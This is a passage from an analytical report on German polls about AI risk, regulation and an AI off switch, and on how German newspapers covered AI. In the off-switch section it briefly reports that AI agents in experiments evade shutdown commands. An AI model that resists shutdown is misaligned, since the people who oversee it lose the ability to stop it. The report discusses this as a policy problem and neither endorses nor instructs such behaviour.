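Differences in wording might have lowered the share of people who saw AI as an opportunity in November. In the spring, people were asked whether they saw AI more as an opportunity or more as a danger (*Gefahr*). In November, according to IT Finanzmagazin, they were asked whether it was an opportunity or a risk for humanity. "Risk" is easier to choose than "danger" because almost anything worth doing carries a risk. The spring question also let people think of their own lives. A pensioner who uses AI to translate letters from her grandchildren might call it an opportunity for herself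 but be less sure that it is one for humanity. If the questions on extinction came first in November, they would also have made people more pessimistic.

Small changes in wording can produce a gap of this size. In an American experiment that Donald Rugg published in 1941, 62 percent said that their country should not allow public speeches against democracy. When the question was whether to *forbid* such speeches, only 46 percent said yes, although the two answers mean the same thing.

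Where Bitkom repeated its question, the change was smaller. Bitkom's *Ein Drittel nutzt KI mindestens einmal pro Woche* (2026) reports that 74 percent saw AI as an opportunity and 23 percent as a danger in 2025, compared with 69 and 27 percent a year later. Older figures are less comparable but suggest that opinion has been very stable. In February 2023, when Bitkom offered four possible answers, 26 percent called AI exclusively an opportunity and 47 percent leaned that way, for a total of 73 percent. In October 2020, before ChatGPT existed, 68 percent saw mainly opportunities, about the same share as in early 2026.

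A second series, from the polling company Ipsos, shows a sharper fall. Its 32-country survey found that 37 percent of Germans thought products and services that use AI had more advantages than disadvantages, down from 49 percent a year earlier (Ipsos, 2026). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data from Stanford University, the German share had risen by 12 points between 2022 and 2025, more than the French or British share. These figures imply that by 2026 the German share had returned to its level in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared.

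The share of Germans who say AI products make them nervous fell from 46 to 41 percent over the same year, while the share who are excited about them fell from 45 to 37 percent, Ipsos reported. Germans apparently felt less strongly about AI than before. This may reflect disappointment, or it may reflect habit, since people rarely feel strongly about software they use every week. Ipsos published these results in July, so they cannot reflect the September warnings.

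Optimism about AI declined in Germany during 2026, by 5 points in one series and 12 in another. The fall from 69 to 56 percent may partly reflect this decline, but Bitkom changed the question, so we can't tell how much.

Germans' general attitudes toward AI are weakly held. In the spring survey, 69 percent saw AI as an opportunity, but 42 percent would rather live in a world without it. The two shares add up to 111 percent, so at least 11 percent of respondents held both views.

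### Why older people are more afraid

Age divides Germans on AI more than any other characteristic in these polls. In 2020, 25 percent of people over 65 believed that machines would take over the world, compared with 15 percent of those under 30. In November 2026, 62 percent of the oldest group were mainly worried about AI that acts on its own, while 58 percent of the youngest were mainly confident about it. People aged 30 to 49 were almost as confident, at 57 percent.

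AI use follows the same pattern. In spring 2026, 74 percent of people under 30 and 78 percent of those aged 30 to 49 used AI at least occasionally, but only 30 percent of those aged 65 and over did. Among users, 32 percent wanted a world without AI, compared with 58 percent of non-users.

Each poll is a single snapshot, so the polls cannot show whether people fear AI because they have not used it or avoid it because they distrust it. If unfamiliarity is the cause, the fear should fade as more people try AI. Bitkom reasoned similarly in 2020, when it recommended education. But among people who do not use AI, 44 percent said they lacked trust in it, so distrust probably keeps some of them from trying it.

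A fear of AI that declines with use may be unfounded, but everyday use may also reveal little about the danger people fear. Germans most often use AI for help with everyday matters such as cooking and repairs. Someone who has received a hundred decent recipes from a chatbot has learned that it is useful, but almost nothing about whether people will be able to switch off its successors. Hinton and Bengio, who know the technology better than almost anyone, still signed the extinction warning.

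Older respondents in 2020 were also the most likely to believe that AI would never work properly. Of those over 65, 37 percent expected it to fall short of the high hopes for it, compared with 22 percent of the young. It is hard to hold both beliefs at once, but different people may have held them. Some older respondents may also have distrusted AI in general and agreed with any criticism the interviewer read out. If so, the same habit would have raised the 61 percent figure from 2026.

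### Germans, Britons and Americans

A fair test of "German Angst" requires polls that ask the same question in several countries, because British and German figures from different pollsters would differ for all the reasons above.

Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 41 percent of Germans said AI products made them nervous, compared with 62 percent of Britons and an average of 50 percent across the 32 countries. Germans were also more excited than Britons, at 37 percent compared with 29 percent. Translation may explain part of the gap in nervousness. The German *nervös* often means jittery, which is slightly stronger than the English "nervous", and some Germans may have been reluctant to agree with it. But the German release translates excitement as *Begeisterung*, which is also stronger than the English word, and more Germans than Britons still agreed with it.

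Germans may be calm about AI because they have noticed less change from it. Only 33 percent said that AI products had fundamentally changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, the second-lowest share among the countries surveyed. In China, 85 percent said so.

The best comparison with the United States is the Pew survey mentioned earlier, in which Germans were less worried than Americans. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, and interviewers reached Germans and Britons by telephone. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. This question is better for comparing countries than one about nervousness alone, because people who tend to agree with any statement have to choose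 between the options.

None of these international questions was about extinction. A Briton who feels nervous about AI products may be thinking of fraudulent phone calls, and an American who is more concerned than excited may be thinking of her job. People can be relaxed about AI in household appliances and frightened of superintelligence. The comparison is still useful against the claim that Bitkom's 49 percent merely reflects a national temperament, since an unusually anxious nation would presumably be anxious about AI in appliances too.

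## What Germans want from AI regulation

Germans may be less nervous about AI than Britons, but most still want it kept under control. What they want done is harder to tell, because polls on regulation tend to mix up whether people want more rules, know the existing ones, trust the state to enforce them, and would accept the drawbacks. A nurse might want strict rules but never have heard of the AI Act, expect the authorities to do nothing, and be furious if her hospital had to wait two years for software that finds tumours earlier. A pollster who asked her only about rules would count her as a firm supporter of regulation.

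### How many want more rules

Many Germans already wanted more AI regulation before ChatGPT was released. *Understanding and shaping artificial intelligence*, a study by Stürz, Mendel and Stumpf for the Bavarian institute bidt, surveyed 1,000 adult internet users in 2020. About half wanted more state control and regulation of AI, while one in seven took the opposite view. About half also thought Germany was in danger of being left behind. Around three quarters said they had no deeper understanding of the term AI, and between 20 and 25 percent gave no opinion on the questions about it.

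Some later polls found much higher support, partly because of their wording. Before the EU adopted the AI Act, TÜV-Verband's *Große Mehrheit fordert gesetzliche Vorgaben für sichere KI* reported that 83 percent of Germans favoured regulating AI. But *Innovation versus Kontrolle* (Fecher, Jost and colleagues, 2025) notes that a 2023 survey again found only about half of internet users in favour of *stronger* regulation. These results can both be true, because someone who thinks the existing rules are about right favours regulation but doesn't want more of it.

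The highest figures come from a Forsa survey of 1,000 people, conducted on 9 and 12 October 2026 for the foreign policy magazine *Internationale Politik*. It asked how important they considered worldwide rules for the use of AI. According to the dpa report *Umfrage*, 70 percent considered them very important and 19 percent important, while 9 percent did not think they mattered. Among people under 30, fewer chose "very important" (47 percent) and more chose "important" (38 percent), but the combined share of 85 percent was close to the 89 percent among all respondents.

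Some respondents were probably reacting to the word "worldwide" as much as to AI. Among voters of the right-wing AfD, 26 percent attached little or no importance to worldwide AI rules, compared with 1 to 4 percent of supporters of the other main parties. But bidt reported that views of AI and its risks did not differ significantly by party in KIRA's April 2023 poll. AfD voters may object more to international agreements than to controlling AI.

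The groups most worried about AI are not always the most supportive of global rules. Across the countries in Pew's 2025 survey, people with less education tended to be more concerned about AI, according to IT-Online. But in the Forsa poll, 79 percent of Germans with the *Abitur*, the university entrance qualification, called worldwide rules very important, compared with 61 percent of those with the most basic school-leaving certificate.

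In Bitkom's November poll, 85 percent of respondents wanted stricter rules for especially powerful AI, IT Finanzmagazin reported. Demand for regulation may well have grown since 2020, but the two polls can't establish this because their questions differed in scope. The rules in the November question would bind only a handful of developers, nearly all of them American or Chinese. The 2020 question was about "more state control" of AI, which respondents could have taken to include the software on their own phones.

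Bitkom's yearly list of worries shows change over time better. In spring 2025, 52 percent of respondents said there were too few rules and controls for AI, the most common worry on the list. The share was about the same a year later.

### What they know about the existing rules

In late 2024, 72 percent of Germans had never heard of the EU AI Act, Europe's main AI law, which the EU had adopted that year. The figure comes from a Forsa poll of 1,001 people for the TÜV Association, reported in The Decoder's *72% of Germans have never heard of the EU AI Act*. The law's first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025, so it had not yet affected anyone. The share has probably fallen since. According to ZNetwork's *What Germans Think About AI*, AI use rose from 53 percent in October 2024 to 65 percent a year later, and some of the new users will have come across the law, though few people use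 chatbots to find out about AI rules.

A second survey suggests that the ignorance goes beyond the name of one law. Euro Security's *Used but not trusted* reports the German results of *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an international study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. In Germany, 91 percent were not aware of any specific legal requirements for AI, yet about a third considered the existing rules sufficient. Since only 9 percent knew of any requirement, roughly a quarter of all respondents must have been satisfied with rules they did not know. Most of those who found the rules inadequate can't have known them either.

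Such answers are therefore poor evidence of what Germans think of the AI Act, though people can reasonably want rules without knowing the existing ones. Their ignorance matters more for what a new law can achieve, because a law can do little to reassure people who don't know it exists. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, between Bitkom's two spring surveys, and the worry about too few rules hardly changed.

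### Which rules, and for which uses

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, imposes strict duties on those it classes as high-risk, and lets developers of low-risk systems adopt voluntary standards. *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?* (Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues, 2026) compared this scheme with 1,421 laypeople's assessments of 48 AI systems. The participants considered all 48 moderately risky and wanted the law to regulate them all without banning any outright.

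Following these answers would mean loosening the AI Act's rules for the riskiest systems and tightening them for the least risky. Social scoring would no longer be banned, and makers of spam filters would have to meet minimum standards. Lima and colleagues conclude that people might support such standards for all AI systems. This is open to doubt because people who know little about a subject tend to choose the middle of a scale, which would make almost any list of unfamiliar systems look moderately risky. People rating risks also have no reason to consider that risk tiers save officials from inspecting spam filters. The study deals with views of a European law, so it applies to Germany only as far as Germans think like its participants.

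When the choice is between remedies for one problem, Germans draw sharper distinctions. Fecher and colleagues surveyed 1,991 people aged 18 to 69 in May 2024 about AI in political communication. If parties used AI more often for their advertising, 62 percent expected political messages to lose credibility and 56 percent expected it to deceive voters. The researchers then asked how useful people found various measures:

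| Measure | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Label AI images that show realistic people or events | 84% |
| Label all AI-generated political content | 83% |
| Label AI content that is obviously artificial | 79% |
| Parties voluntarily do without AI | 48% |
| Ban AI in political communication completely | 38% (32% against) |

People who saw more danger in AI were more likely to support every kind of measure, especially bans. People with more education, knowledge of AI or curiosity about technology were more likely to support labels and less likely to support bans. The participants were paid members of a commercial online panel, so the survey missed people who don't use the internet. Those people might well be more willing to ban AI.

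Labels are popular partly because they require little change from those who must apply them. The AI Act has required labels on audiovisual AI content since August 2026, according to GWA's *Agenturumfrage Neue Pflicht zur KI-Kennzeichnung (EU AI Act)* (2026), a survey of 55 heads of advertising agencies. Two thirds of them welcomed the duty, and 85 percent expected it to have no effect on their use of AI in campaigns. Fecher and colleagues add that a label only works if people notice it.

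A tougher measure can also win a majority if the target is unpopular enough. In a May 2026 survey for the campaign group Campact, forsa (2026) asked how online platforms should treat manipulated AI content. 67 percent wanted platforms to block it before upload, and 29 percent wanted a check only after publication and a complaint. Among people under 30, the split was 58 to 41. In its question, forsa did not mention that blocking such content in advance requires platforms to scan everything users upload and will sometimes stop satire or harmless jokes.

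Germans want rules for AI, but they also strongly want it to be used, even by the state. In spring 2025, Bitkom found that 82 percent of respondents wanted AI in public administration, 79 percent in health care, 71 percent in the police and 56 percent in the courts. Support fell short of a majority in only a few fields, including the armed forces (48 percent) and politics (46 percent).

*International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities* (Jungherr, 2026) examines attitudes to police and military uses, drawing on a January 2026 bidt survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. The police uses included live facial recognition, monitoring public spaces and predicting crimes. The military uses ranged from planning evacuation routes to weapons that destroy targets autonomously. Germans were less supportive than people elsewhere but still broadly permissive towards many of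 these uses, and Jungherr considers it too simple to describe the German public as uniformly sceptical of AI.

In both fields, people who thought AI greatly benefits society were much more likely to accept the state using it. Jungherr concludes that opinions on police AI are not just "privacy attitudes in disguise". This is a problem for those who put data protection first, because many citizens seem fairly relaxed about cameras that could record who attends a demonstration. The Constitutional Court worried about such recording in 1983. The survey does not show that people would stay relaxed after a wrongful arrest, and constitutional rights exist partly to protect people from what a majority finds acceptable. Jungherr also suggests that elite debate and media coverage may overstate public resistance to AI. That is plausible, but the survey did not measure coverage.

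### Whom they trust to enforce the rules

People who want AI regulated may still doubt that the rules will be enforced. In KIRA's 2023 poll, 72.4 percent had little or no trust in the state to regulate AI adequately, and only 6.3 percent had some or great trust. In a Forsa poll for the TÜV Association, 68 percent had little trust (45 percent) or no trust (23 percent) in policy in Germany and Europe to limit the negative effects of AI through laws.

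Both organisations stood to benefit from such results. The TÜV poll also came just after the German government collapsed, when it was unlikely to inspire trust in its policies, on AI or anything else. Börsen-Zeitung's *TÜV calls for swift implementation of the EU AI Act in Germany* reports that the association still pressed for the law. The Decoder interprets the answers as a general distrust of politics because so few respondents knew the law, and that seems right.

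Pew found more trust among Germans in early 2025 than Forsa had a few months earlier. Across the nine EU countries Pew surveyed, a median of 54 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI, and IT-Online reports that this trust was highest in Germany and the Netherlands. At least 54 percent of Germans must therefore have trusted the EU, whereas no more than 32 percent of Forsa's respondents could have expressed trust.

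Opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much over one winter. Forsa asked about results, and someone may consider the EU a competent regulator but still doubt that laws will prevent much harm. Pew Research Center also asked about trust in the United States and China, which may have made the EU look good by comparison. A median of 37 percent trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and a median of 27 percent trusted China.

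Many Germans may also prefer to have AI regulated above the national level. That would fit the popularity of worldwide rules in the Forsa poll and the Melbourne study, in which 75 percent of Germans wanted internationally agreed standards. But Germans are not necessarily unusually distrustful of their own regulators. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of only 55 percent across 25 countries trust their own country to regulate AI, so such doubts are common elsewhere too.

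### What 92 percent agreement to an off switch shows

In Bitkom's November release, 92 percent of respondents want an off switch for all AI systems. Fear of extinction cannot be the main reason. According to *manage it*, agreement was above 90 percent in every age group, while only 34 percent of people under 30 feared that AI could wipe out humanity. More than half of the young respondents must therefore have wanted the switch without fearing extinction.

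It is hard to think of a reason to say no. An off switch sounds like a safety feature that one hopes never to need, and Bitkom's results attach no price to it. A real one would raise several problems:

- Somebody has to hold it. Anthropic's German customers found themselves at the wrong end of an off switch in June 2026.
- Many AI models are available for anyone to download. Nobody can switch off thousands of private copies, so a switch for *all* systems would mean an end to publishing such models, on which many German companies and universities rely.
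- Once a hospital or a power grid depends on an AI system, turning it off can itself cost lives. Attackers would also take an interest in the button.
- The switch has to work against a system that may resist it. Hagendorff's point that AI agents in experiments already evade shutdown commands applies here, and no law can settle it by decree.

Many of the 92 percent were probably asking for something that the AI Act already partly provided for. The Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar, although the Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules.

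The result still shows that no sizeable group in Germany, young or old, objects to the principle that people must be able to stop an AI system. Almost everyone would support a politician who defended that principle, but she would lose some of that support once she explained how she meant to apply it.

In a European survey by the consultancy Sopra Steria, which IT Finanzmagazin also mentions, 94 percent of customers wanted to approve every bank transaction personally before an AI agent carried it out. This gives a slightly better idea of how much inconvenience people would accept for control, since approving every payment takes time and removes much of the point of an agent. But respondents answered before they had to approve dozens of payments a month, and in practice they might start approving them without checking, as people often do when they click "accept all" on cookie banners.

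### Would they accept the costs?

Bitkom's 2025 survey offers a rough test of how firmly people stick to a preference when it is inconvenient. When asked which countries' AI providers they would consider, 53 percent of respondents ruled out the United States. But 67 percent used generative AI at least now and then, and at most 3 percent could have used only the Chinese program DeepSeek or programs not on Bitkom's list. All the other programs on the list were American, so at least 64 percent used an American product. At least 17 percent of respondents must therefore have used American AI despite ruling out American providers.

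Some Germans who distrust foreign AI programs use them because their employer bought them, and others may have found no German program as good. Many people also use AI in general without trusting it. In the German part of the Melbourne study, 66 percent used AI and only 32 percent were prepared to trust the information it gave them, according to KPMG's *Between everyday life and concern* (2025). These opinions are sincere, but people set them aside quite easily. Support for regulation might also weaken if regulation made a favourite program slower or more expensive.

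In April 2023 a majority of Germans wanted stricter rules for developing AI, Tagesspiegel (2023) reported, and the digital minister, Volker Wissing, called for regulation at the European level. That same month, soon after the pause letter, KIRA asked whether people were for or against developing new AI technologies. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 37.5 to 29.3 percent but were not a majority, and 29.9 percent were neutral. Opposition was also firmer, with 17.6 percent clearly against and 9.6 percent clearly in favour.

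By contrast, a large majority backed slowing AI development in the September 2026 poll that epd reported. AI had become far more capable between the two polls, and the attack on Hugging Face had made the danger easier to picture. But slowing AI development is a milder demand than opposing new AI altogether, so the two polls do not prove that Germans changed their minds.

The clearest trade-off question comes from the United States, where the polling company Gallup asked people in spring 2025 whether they preferred rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then develops more slowly, or the fastest possible development, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9 percent chose speed. The Future of Life Institute's American poll on superintelligence fits this pattern. In Britain, 72 percent of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing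 Institute said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, but that question, like most of the German ones, did not include a trade-off.

These questions differ too much to rank the three countries, but nothing in the answers suggests that only Germans want control. The Gallup result also makes it less likely that German support would collapse once a drawback was mentioned. Slower development is easy to accept, though, because the burden seems to fall on technology companies. A harder question would be whether Germany should insist on independent tests if German firms then got new models a year after their American competitors, or if patients had to wait for a better diagnosis.

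In summer 2025, 93 percent of the firms that considered themselves affected by the AI Act told Bitkom that complying would take a fairly or very large effort. Some of that effort will lead to higher prices or delayed products for customers, and none of these German polls measured whether customers would mind.

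## What German news media have reported about AI risk

The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (FAZ) published an argument about human extinction through technology in 2000, 23 years before the one-sentence statement of May 2023. In 2014, the paper ran another long debate about computers, this time presenting Google as the danger.

### From robots to Google

In June 2000 the FAZ's culture section printed a German translation of Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which had appeared in the American magazine *Wired* that spring. Joy had co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist, so critics could hardly dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

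Joy worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because engineered organisms, microscopic machines and intelligent robots might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group might also need little more than knowledge to make them, while building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large plants. Joy expected roughly human-level computing power by about 2030 and thought intelligent robots could then displace humanity. He asked scientists to give up the most dangerous research altogether, a far more drastic demand than the six-month halt proposed in the pause letter.

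Frank Schirrmacher, the co-publisher responsible for the feuilleton, kept the subject going for months with further essays and interviews. Three weeks after Joy's essay, the feuilleton filled several pages with part of the letter sequence of the newly decoded human genome, and genetics soon received more attention than robots. This is understandable, since nobody had proposed a law on robots, but the Bundestag had to decide whether to allow imports of embryonic stem cells.

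The 2014 debate followed Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. In February Martin Schulz, then president of the European Parliament, warned in the FAZ of technological totalitarianism. In April Mathias Döpfner, head of the publisher Axel Springer, admitted in an open letter to Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, that Axel Springer was afraid of Google. A month later the economics minister, Sigmar Gabriel, considered whether the state might have to break up Google.

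The contributors of 2014 asked who controls people through their data, whereas Joy had asked whether people could keep control of their machines. Some of the contributors had a commercial interest in the question, as Springer competed with Google for advertising and needed its search engine to bring readers to its websites. Nick Bostrom took up Joy's question in *Superintelligence*, published in English and German that same year, but it did not dominate the debate.

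Only the second debate fits German intellectuals' reputation for worrying about data. Both debates show what one influential editor considered urgent, but finding out what German newspapers routinely printed about AI requires counting articles.

### How a program sorts articles by topic

Before Bitkom changed its position on AI risk, it complained in *AI*, a series of booklets meant to demystify the technology, that horror scenarios from science fiction often shape the public debate. It also said that the all-powerful AI belongs in fantasy literature. If such scenarios often shaped news coverage, a large set of articles should mention superintelligence frequently.

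Kieslich, Došenović and Marcinkowski (2022), in *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*, provide the best evidence on German coverage of AI before ChatGPT. They worked for MeMo:KI, a research project that monitored German public opinion and media coverage of AI. They collected articles from 2018 to 2021 that had "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the title or opening paragraph, removed 520 duplicates and kept 4,968. The national, regional and specialist outlets they sampled accounted for about 56 percent of the German print readership and 37 percent of the online news readership.

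Nobody can easily read and sort that many articles, so they used topic modelling. The program knows nothing about AI and does not understand German. It receives the number of times each word occurs in each article and looks for groups of words that tend to turn up together. Each group is a "topic", and each article is a mixture of topics. In the usual notation, the probability that a word *w* appears in an article *d* is

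p(w | d) = Σₖ γ(d,k) · β(k,w)

where γ(d,k) is the share of topic *k* in the article and β(k,w) is how common the word is within that topic. The program adjusts both sets of numbers until they fit the words actually printed as well as possible.

Suppose *Menschheit* (humanity) makes up 2 percent of the words in a topic about the distant future and almost none of the words in a topic about finance. If an article on Tesla's share price is 10 percent "future" and 90 percent "finance", then under the model *Menschheit* should make up 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 percent, of its words. That is two mentions in a thousand-word article, perhaps in a paragraph where Elon Musk warns about AI.

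Kieslich and colleagues had to decide how many topics the program should look for, and they chose 26 because that number gave the most stable and easily interpreted result. Two of them then read each topic's typical words and sample articles, named the topics independently and compared their names. One topic had no clear meaning, which left 25. With a smaller number, the program might have put articles about superintelligence into a general topic on ethics instead of a separate one.

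### Four years with hardly any science fiction

The 25 topics fall into six categories: economy, science, technology, politics, ethics and society, and arts and culture. The seven economic topics make up about 32 percent of the coverage. The table lists some of the 25 topics. The second column gives each topic's average share across all articles, and the third gives the number of articles in which it took up more than half the text.

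| Topic | Share of coverage | Articles mainly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Events such as trade fairs and lectures | 5.5% | 130 |
| Universities | 5.4% | 109 |
| Finance and investment | 5.1% | 99 |
| Smart products | 4.8% | 141 |
| AI in novels, films and television | 4.2% | 85 |
| Guidelines and regulation | 4.2% | 119 |
| Ethics, especially discrimination | 3.8% | 31 |
| The future of AI, including superintelligence | 2.7% | 27 |
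| Military uses | 2.4% | 45 |

The future of AI ranks twentieth out of 25 topics. Its most distinctive words include *Menschheit* (humanity), *Bewusstsein* (consciousness) and the name of Stephen Hawking, the physicist who warned about AI. The topic also covers utopias and philosophical essays, so its 2.7 percent share of coverage overstates how much was about danger. The 27 articles mainly about it, spread over four years and more than thirty outlets, average about one every two months. In this period, German readers were three times as likely to come across an article about AI in a novel or crime drama as a serious one about superintelligence.

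Bitkom's complaint therefore finds little support in the news of those years, though it may still have been true of films or private conversation. Kieslich and colleagues also had few articles from the tabloid *Bild*, which might be more likely to run horror stories. Its editions contributed 132 articles in total, compared with 661 from the FAZ and its website, and articles behind *Bild*'s paywall were missing. Regional papers gave the topic a slightly larger share of their AI coverage (3.9 percent) than national outlets did (2.7 percent).

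The same figures fit poorly with the view that German media put data protection, work and ethics first. Neither data protection nor work has its own topic. The General Data Protection Regulation appears among the typical words for the topic of guidelines and regulation, and the labour market appears mostly in reports on business surveys. Ethics has its own topic, but only 31 articles were mainly about it, barely more than for superintelligence. Regional papers mostly covered AI when a university received money or someone gave a lecture nearby.

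An older, larger study had similar results. Sarah Fischer and Cornelius Puschmann analysed more than 16,000 articles published in German media and specialist blogs between 2005 and 2020, including articles about algorithms in general, according to Kieslich and colleagues. Business topics made up 42.5 percent, social and political ones 31.5 percent and technical ones 26 percent. The social and political share is much higher than in the MeMo:KI data, probably because "algorithm" brings in more articles about social media and surveillance than "artificial intelligence" does. According to Grittmann and colleagues, Fischer and Puschmann also found that this share had shrunk considerably over time.

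Coverage depended heavily on events. It rose when the federal government published its AI strategy at the end of 2018, fell when the pandemic began, and recovered in 2021 when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The pandemic cut the number of articles in the regional press to between a fifth and a third of its peak. AI had not become less important in March 2020, so the volume of coverage is a poor measure of how seriously editors take a subject.

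### The boom of 2023

The chatbots increased coverage of AI within weeks. bpb's *Veröffentlichte Artikel über Künstliche Intelligenz* (2024), a chart from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, shows MeMo:KI's monthly count of articles on AI in the 34 news outlets with the largest market shares. They published an average of 108 articles a month in 2020, 122 in 2021 and 113 in 2022. The count rose to 365 in January 2023 and 552 in February, fell to 500 in March, and rose again to 576 in April and 674 in May, about six times the 2022 average.

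Extinction warnings did not start the boom. Coverage had almost quintupled by February, before the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, too late to have much effect on May's figure. The letter may have contributed to the rise in April, but so may Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the German inquiries that followed. Existential risk became news in Germany when editors were already eager for stories about AI.

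According to *MeMo:KI*, coders at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) read the title and opening of each article for the project's monthly monitor and assigned it to exactly one topic. This method is easier to check than a topic model but loses more information. An article that opens with Microsoft's profits and reaches Geoffrey Hinton's warning in the ninth paragraph, for example, counts as business. The project found that coverage dealt mainly with the economy, especially gains in efficiency, and mentioned opportunities more often than risks. In its general project description, however, CAIS bases the claim that opportunities outweigh risks in coverage on Fischer and Puschmann, whose data end in 2020, so it may not apply to the months after ChatGPT's release.

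In a study by Grittmann and colleagues, coders read 2,217 articles from nine national outlets, published between December 2022 and November 2023, and recorded what had prompted each one. The FAZ supplied 585 articles, more than any other outlet, and the website of ARD's evening news only 84. Opinions and assessments of AI, especially of its risks and opportunities, prompted 27 percent of the articles, the use of AI in particular fields 26 percent, and news from the AI industry 23.5 percent. Political demands, debates and decisions prompted 10 percent, misuse of AI 3 percent, and protests and lawsuits 2 percent.

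News from the industry made up 44 percent of the AI articles on the ARD site but only 9 percent in the left-wing *taz*. ARD's news has a much larger audience than the *taz*, and the people who rely on it saw AI presented largely as a story about companies.

In a separate automated count of 24,263 mentions of people and organisations, 67 percent referred to business, 18 percent to politics, 13 percent to science and 2 percent to campaign groups and unions. OpenAI and its head, Sam Altman, received almost a fifth of the mentions. The count includes people and organisations that were named but not quoted, and it does not separate criticism from praise. Still, German journalists do not appear to rely mainly on data protection commissioners when they cover AI.

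### Do the papers put ethics first?

If German journalists neglected extinction because they cared more about present harms, they should have covered those harms extensively. In a study published by a trade-union foundation, Grittmann and colleagues asked whether the debate leaves out social justice. It does not, though the researchers were not satisfied with what they found. About 27 percent of the articles touched on social consequences, and the share was highest in the *taz*, at 44.5 percent.

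That share is sizable, but it includes every article that raised the subject at all, and the researchers found that most dealt with it superficially, often in a few keywords. Articles rarely discussed in depth what could be done about inequality. Many that raised a social problem went on to praise AI's opportunities. For example, an article about lost jobs might end with a politician promising new ones. The researchers suspected that it had become hard to publish criticism of the technology without including some praise for it.

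IG Metall's foundation has an interest in concluding that newspapers should write more about social justice, and another reader might not call the coverage "superficial", but the details support that judgement. In the articles about social justice, unions appeared 223 times, mostly in connection with jobs that AI might replace. Much of this coverage concerned the Hollywood strikes, and a reader could have learned more about American screenwriters than about what German works councils can do. IG Metall itself was mentioned three times.

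Within these articles, journalists wrote mainly about work, the power that comes with owning data, and discrimination. The first two topics fit the German reputation fairly well, but that reputation describes about a quarter of the coverage, and much of that quarter raises these issues only in passing. Journalists mentioned AI's use of energy and water, underpaid data workers in poorer countries, and unequal chances at school only occasionally.

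In *Diversität in der Berichterstattung über die sozialen Folgen Künstlicher Intelligenz*, Brink and Grittmann re-examined the roughly 600 articles from this collection that raised social inequality, to see which groups they described as disadvantaged. About 150 mentioned discrimination. The journalists wrote mostly about women and racism, for example when image generators produced sexualised pictures of women or when an algorithm moved black patients down a transplant list. Old people, disabled people and the poor appeared far less often, though two newspapers did report that AI video surveillance could drive homeless people out of public places.

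Brink and Grittmann selected articles about inequality, so their study cannot show how common the subject was in the news overall. It does show that even when editors covered present harms, their selection was narrow and depended on particular events. When the federal anti-discrimination commissioner, Ferda Ataman, published proposals on AI on 30 August 2023, at least five of the nine outlets reported them that day. Groups that AI disadvantages are unlikely to get such attention without an official statement or a scandal.

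These researchers would like more coverage of present harms, and safety researchers would presumably like more serious coverage of loss of control. Both can complain with some justification that product launches and company news took up that space. This makes it less plausible that either topic crowded out the other, at least in German newspapers.

### Falling behind as the main danger

A topic model shows what an article is about, but not how the article frames it. "Experts fear the end of humanity" and "Why fear of the end of humanity is nonsense" contain much the same words, so they would be assigned to the same topic. Someone has to read the articles to identify their frames.

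In *The making of AI society*, Köstler and Ossewaarde (2021) compared 270 pages of German government documents on AI with a small sample of 47 newspaper articles from the FAZ, *Die Welt*, *Die Zeit* and the *taz*, all from March 2018 to November 2019. They coded each text for the elements of Entman's definition of a frame.

The government presented AI as the key to Germany's future, a solution to problems from climate change to energy supply, and a chance to renew the label "Made in Germany". It saw a danger that Germany would hesitate while the United States and China took the lead. The newspapers largely adopted this framing. *Die Welt* wrote that the "triumphal march" of German products was in danger and that doubters should not control the debate. Köstler and Ossewaarde had expected left-leaning papers to be more critical of the government, but found no significant difference between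 them and conservative ones.

The newspapers added two frames of their own. The first presented AI as a "black box", with neither the technology nor the government's plans for it clear, and billions promised without concrete measures. The second presented "ethical AI" as a fig leaf. An article in the FAZ argued that talk of ethics justified existing conditions and distracted from questions about power and wealth, and another called trustworthy AI a marketing story invented by industry.

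In the second frame, some German papers suspected that talk of ethics was a sales technique. Metzinger made a similar complaint the same year about "ethics washing" in Brussels. Distrust of the industry's noble motives was therefore well established in the German press before any AI company warned of extinction.

Köstler and Ossewaarde's study has two limitations. One of them did most of the coding and the other revised it, so there is no measure of how often two independent readers would have agreed. They also started with articles commenting on the government's strategy and found more by searching for "artificial intelligence" combined with "competition", "participation" and "innovation", which would very likely have missed an essay on superintelligence. The study is good evidence that newspapers shared the government's fear of falling behind, but it cannot show that they ignored extinction.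 *Power dynamics in AI discourse* (2025), a dissertation covering 2012 to 2021, examines how German media and politicians influenced each other, whereas Köstler and Ossewaarde mainly assumed that newspapers repeat or contest what governments say.

### Who counted existential risk?

None of these studies had a category for existential risk alone. Kieslich and colleagues came closest with their topic on the future of AI.

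The categories in the study by Grittmann and colleagues reveal almost nothing about which risks or benefits of AI the articles covered. The 27 percent of articles prompted by opinions on risks and opportunities would include both a report of Hinton warning of human extinction and a report of a management consultant predicting a productivity boom. The figure therefore doesn't show whether German papers discussed the dangers of AI, or its benefits, at length.

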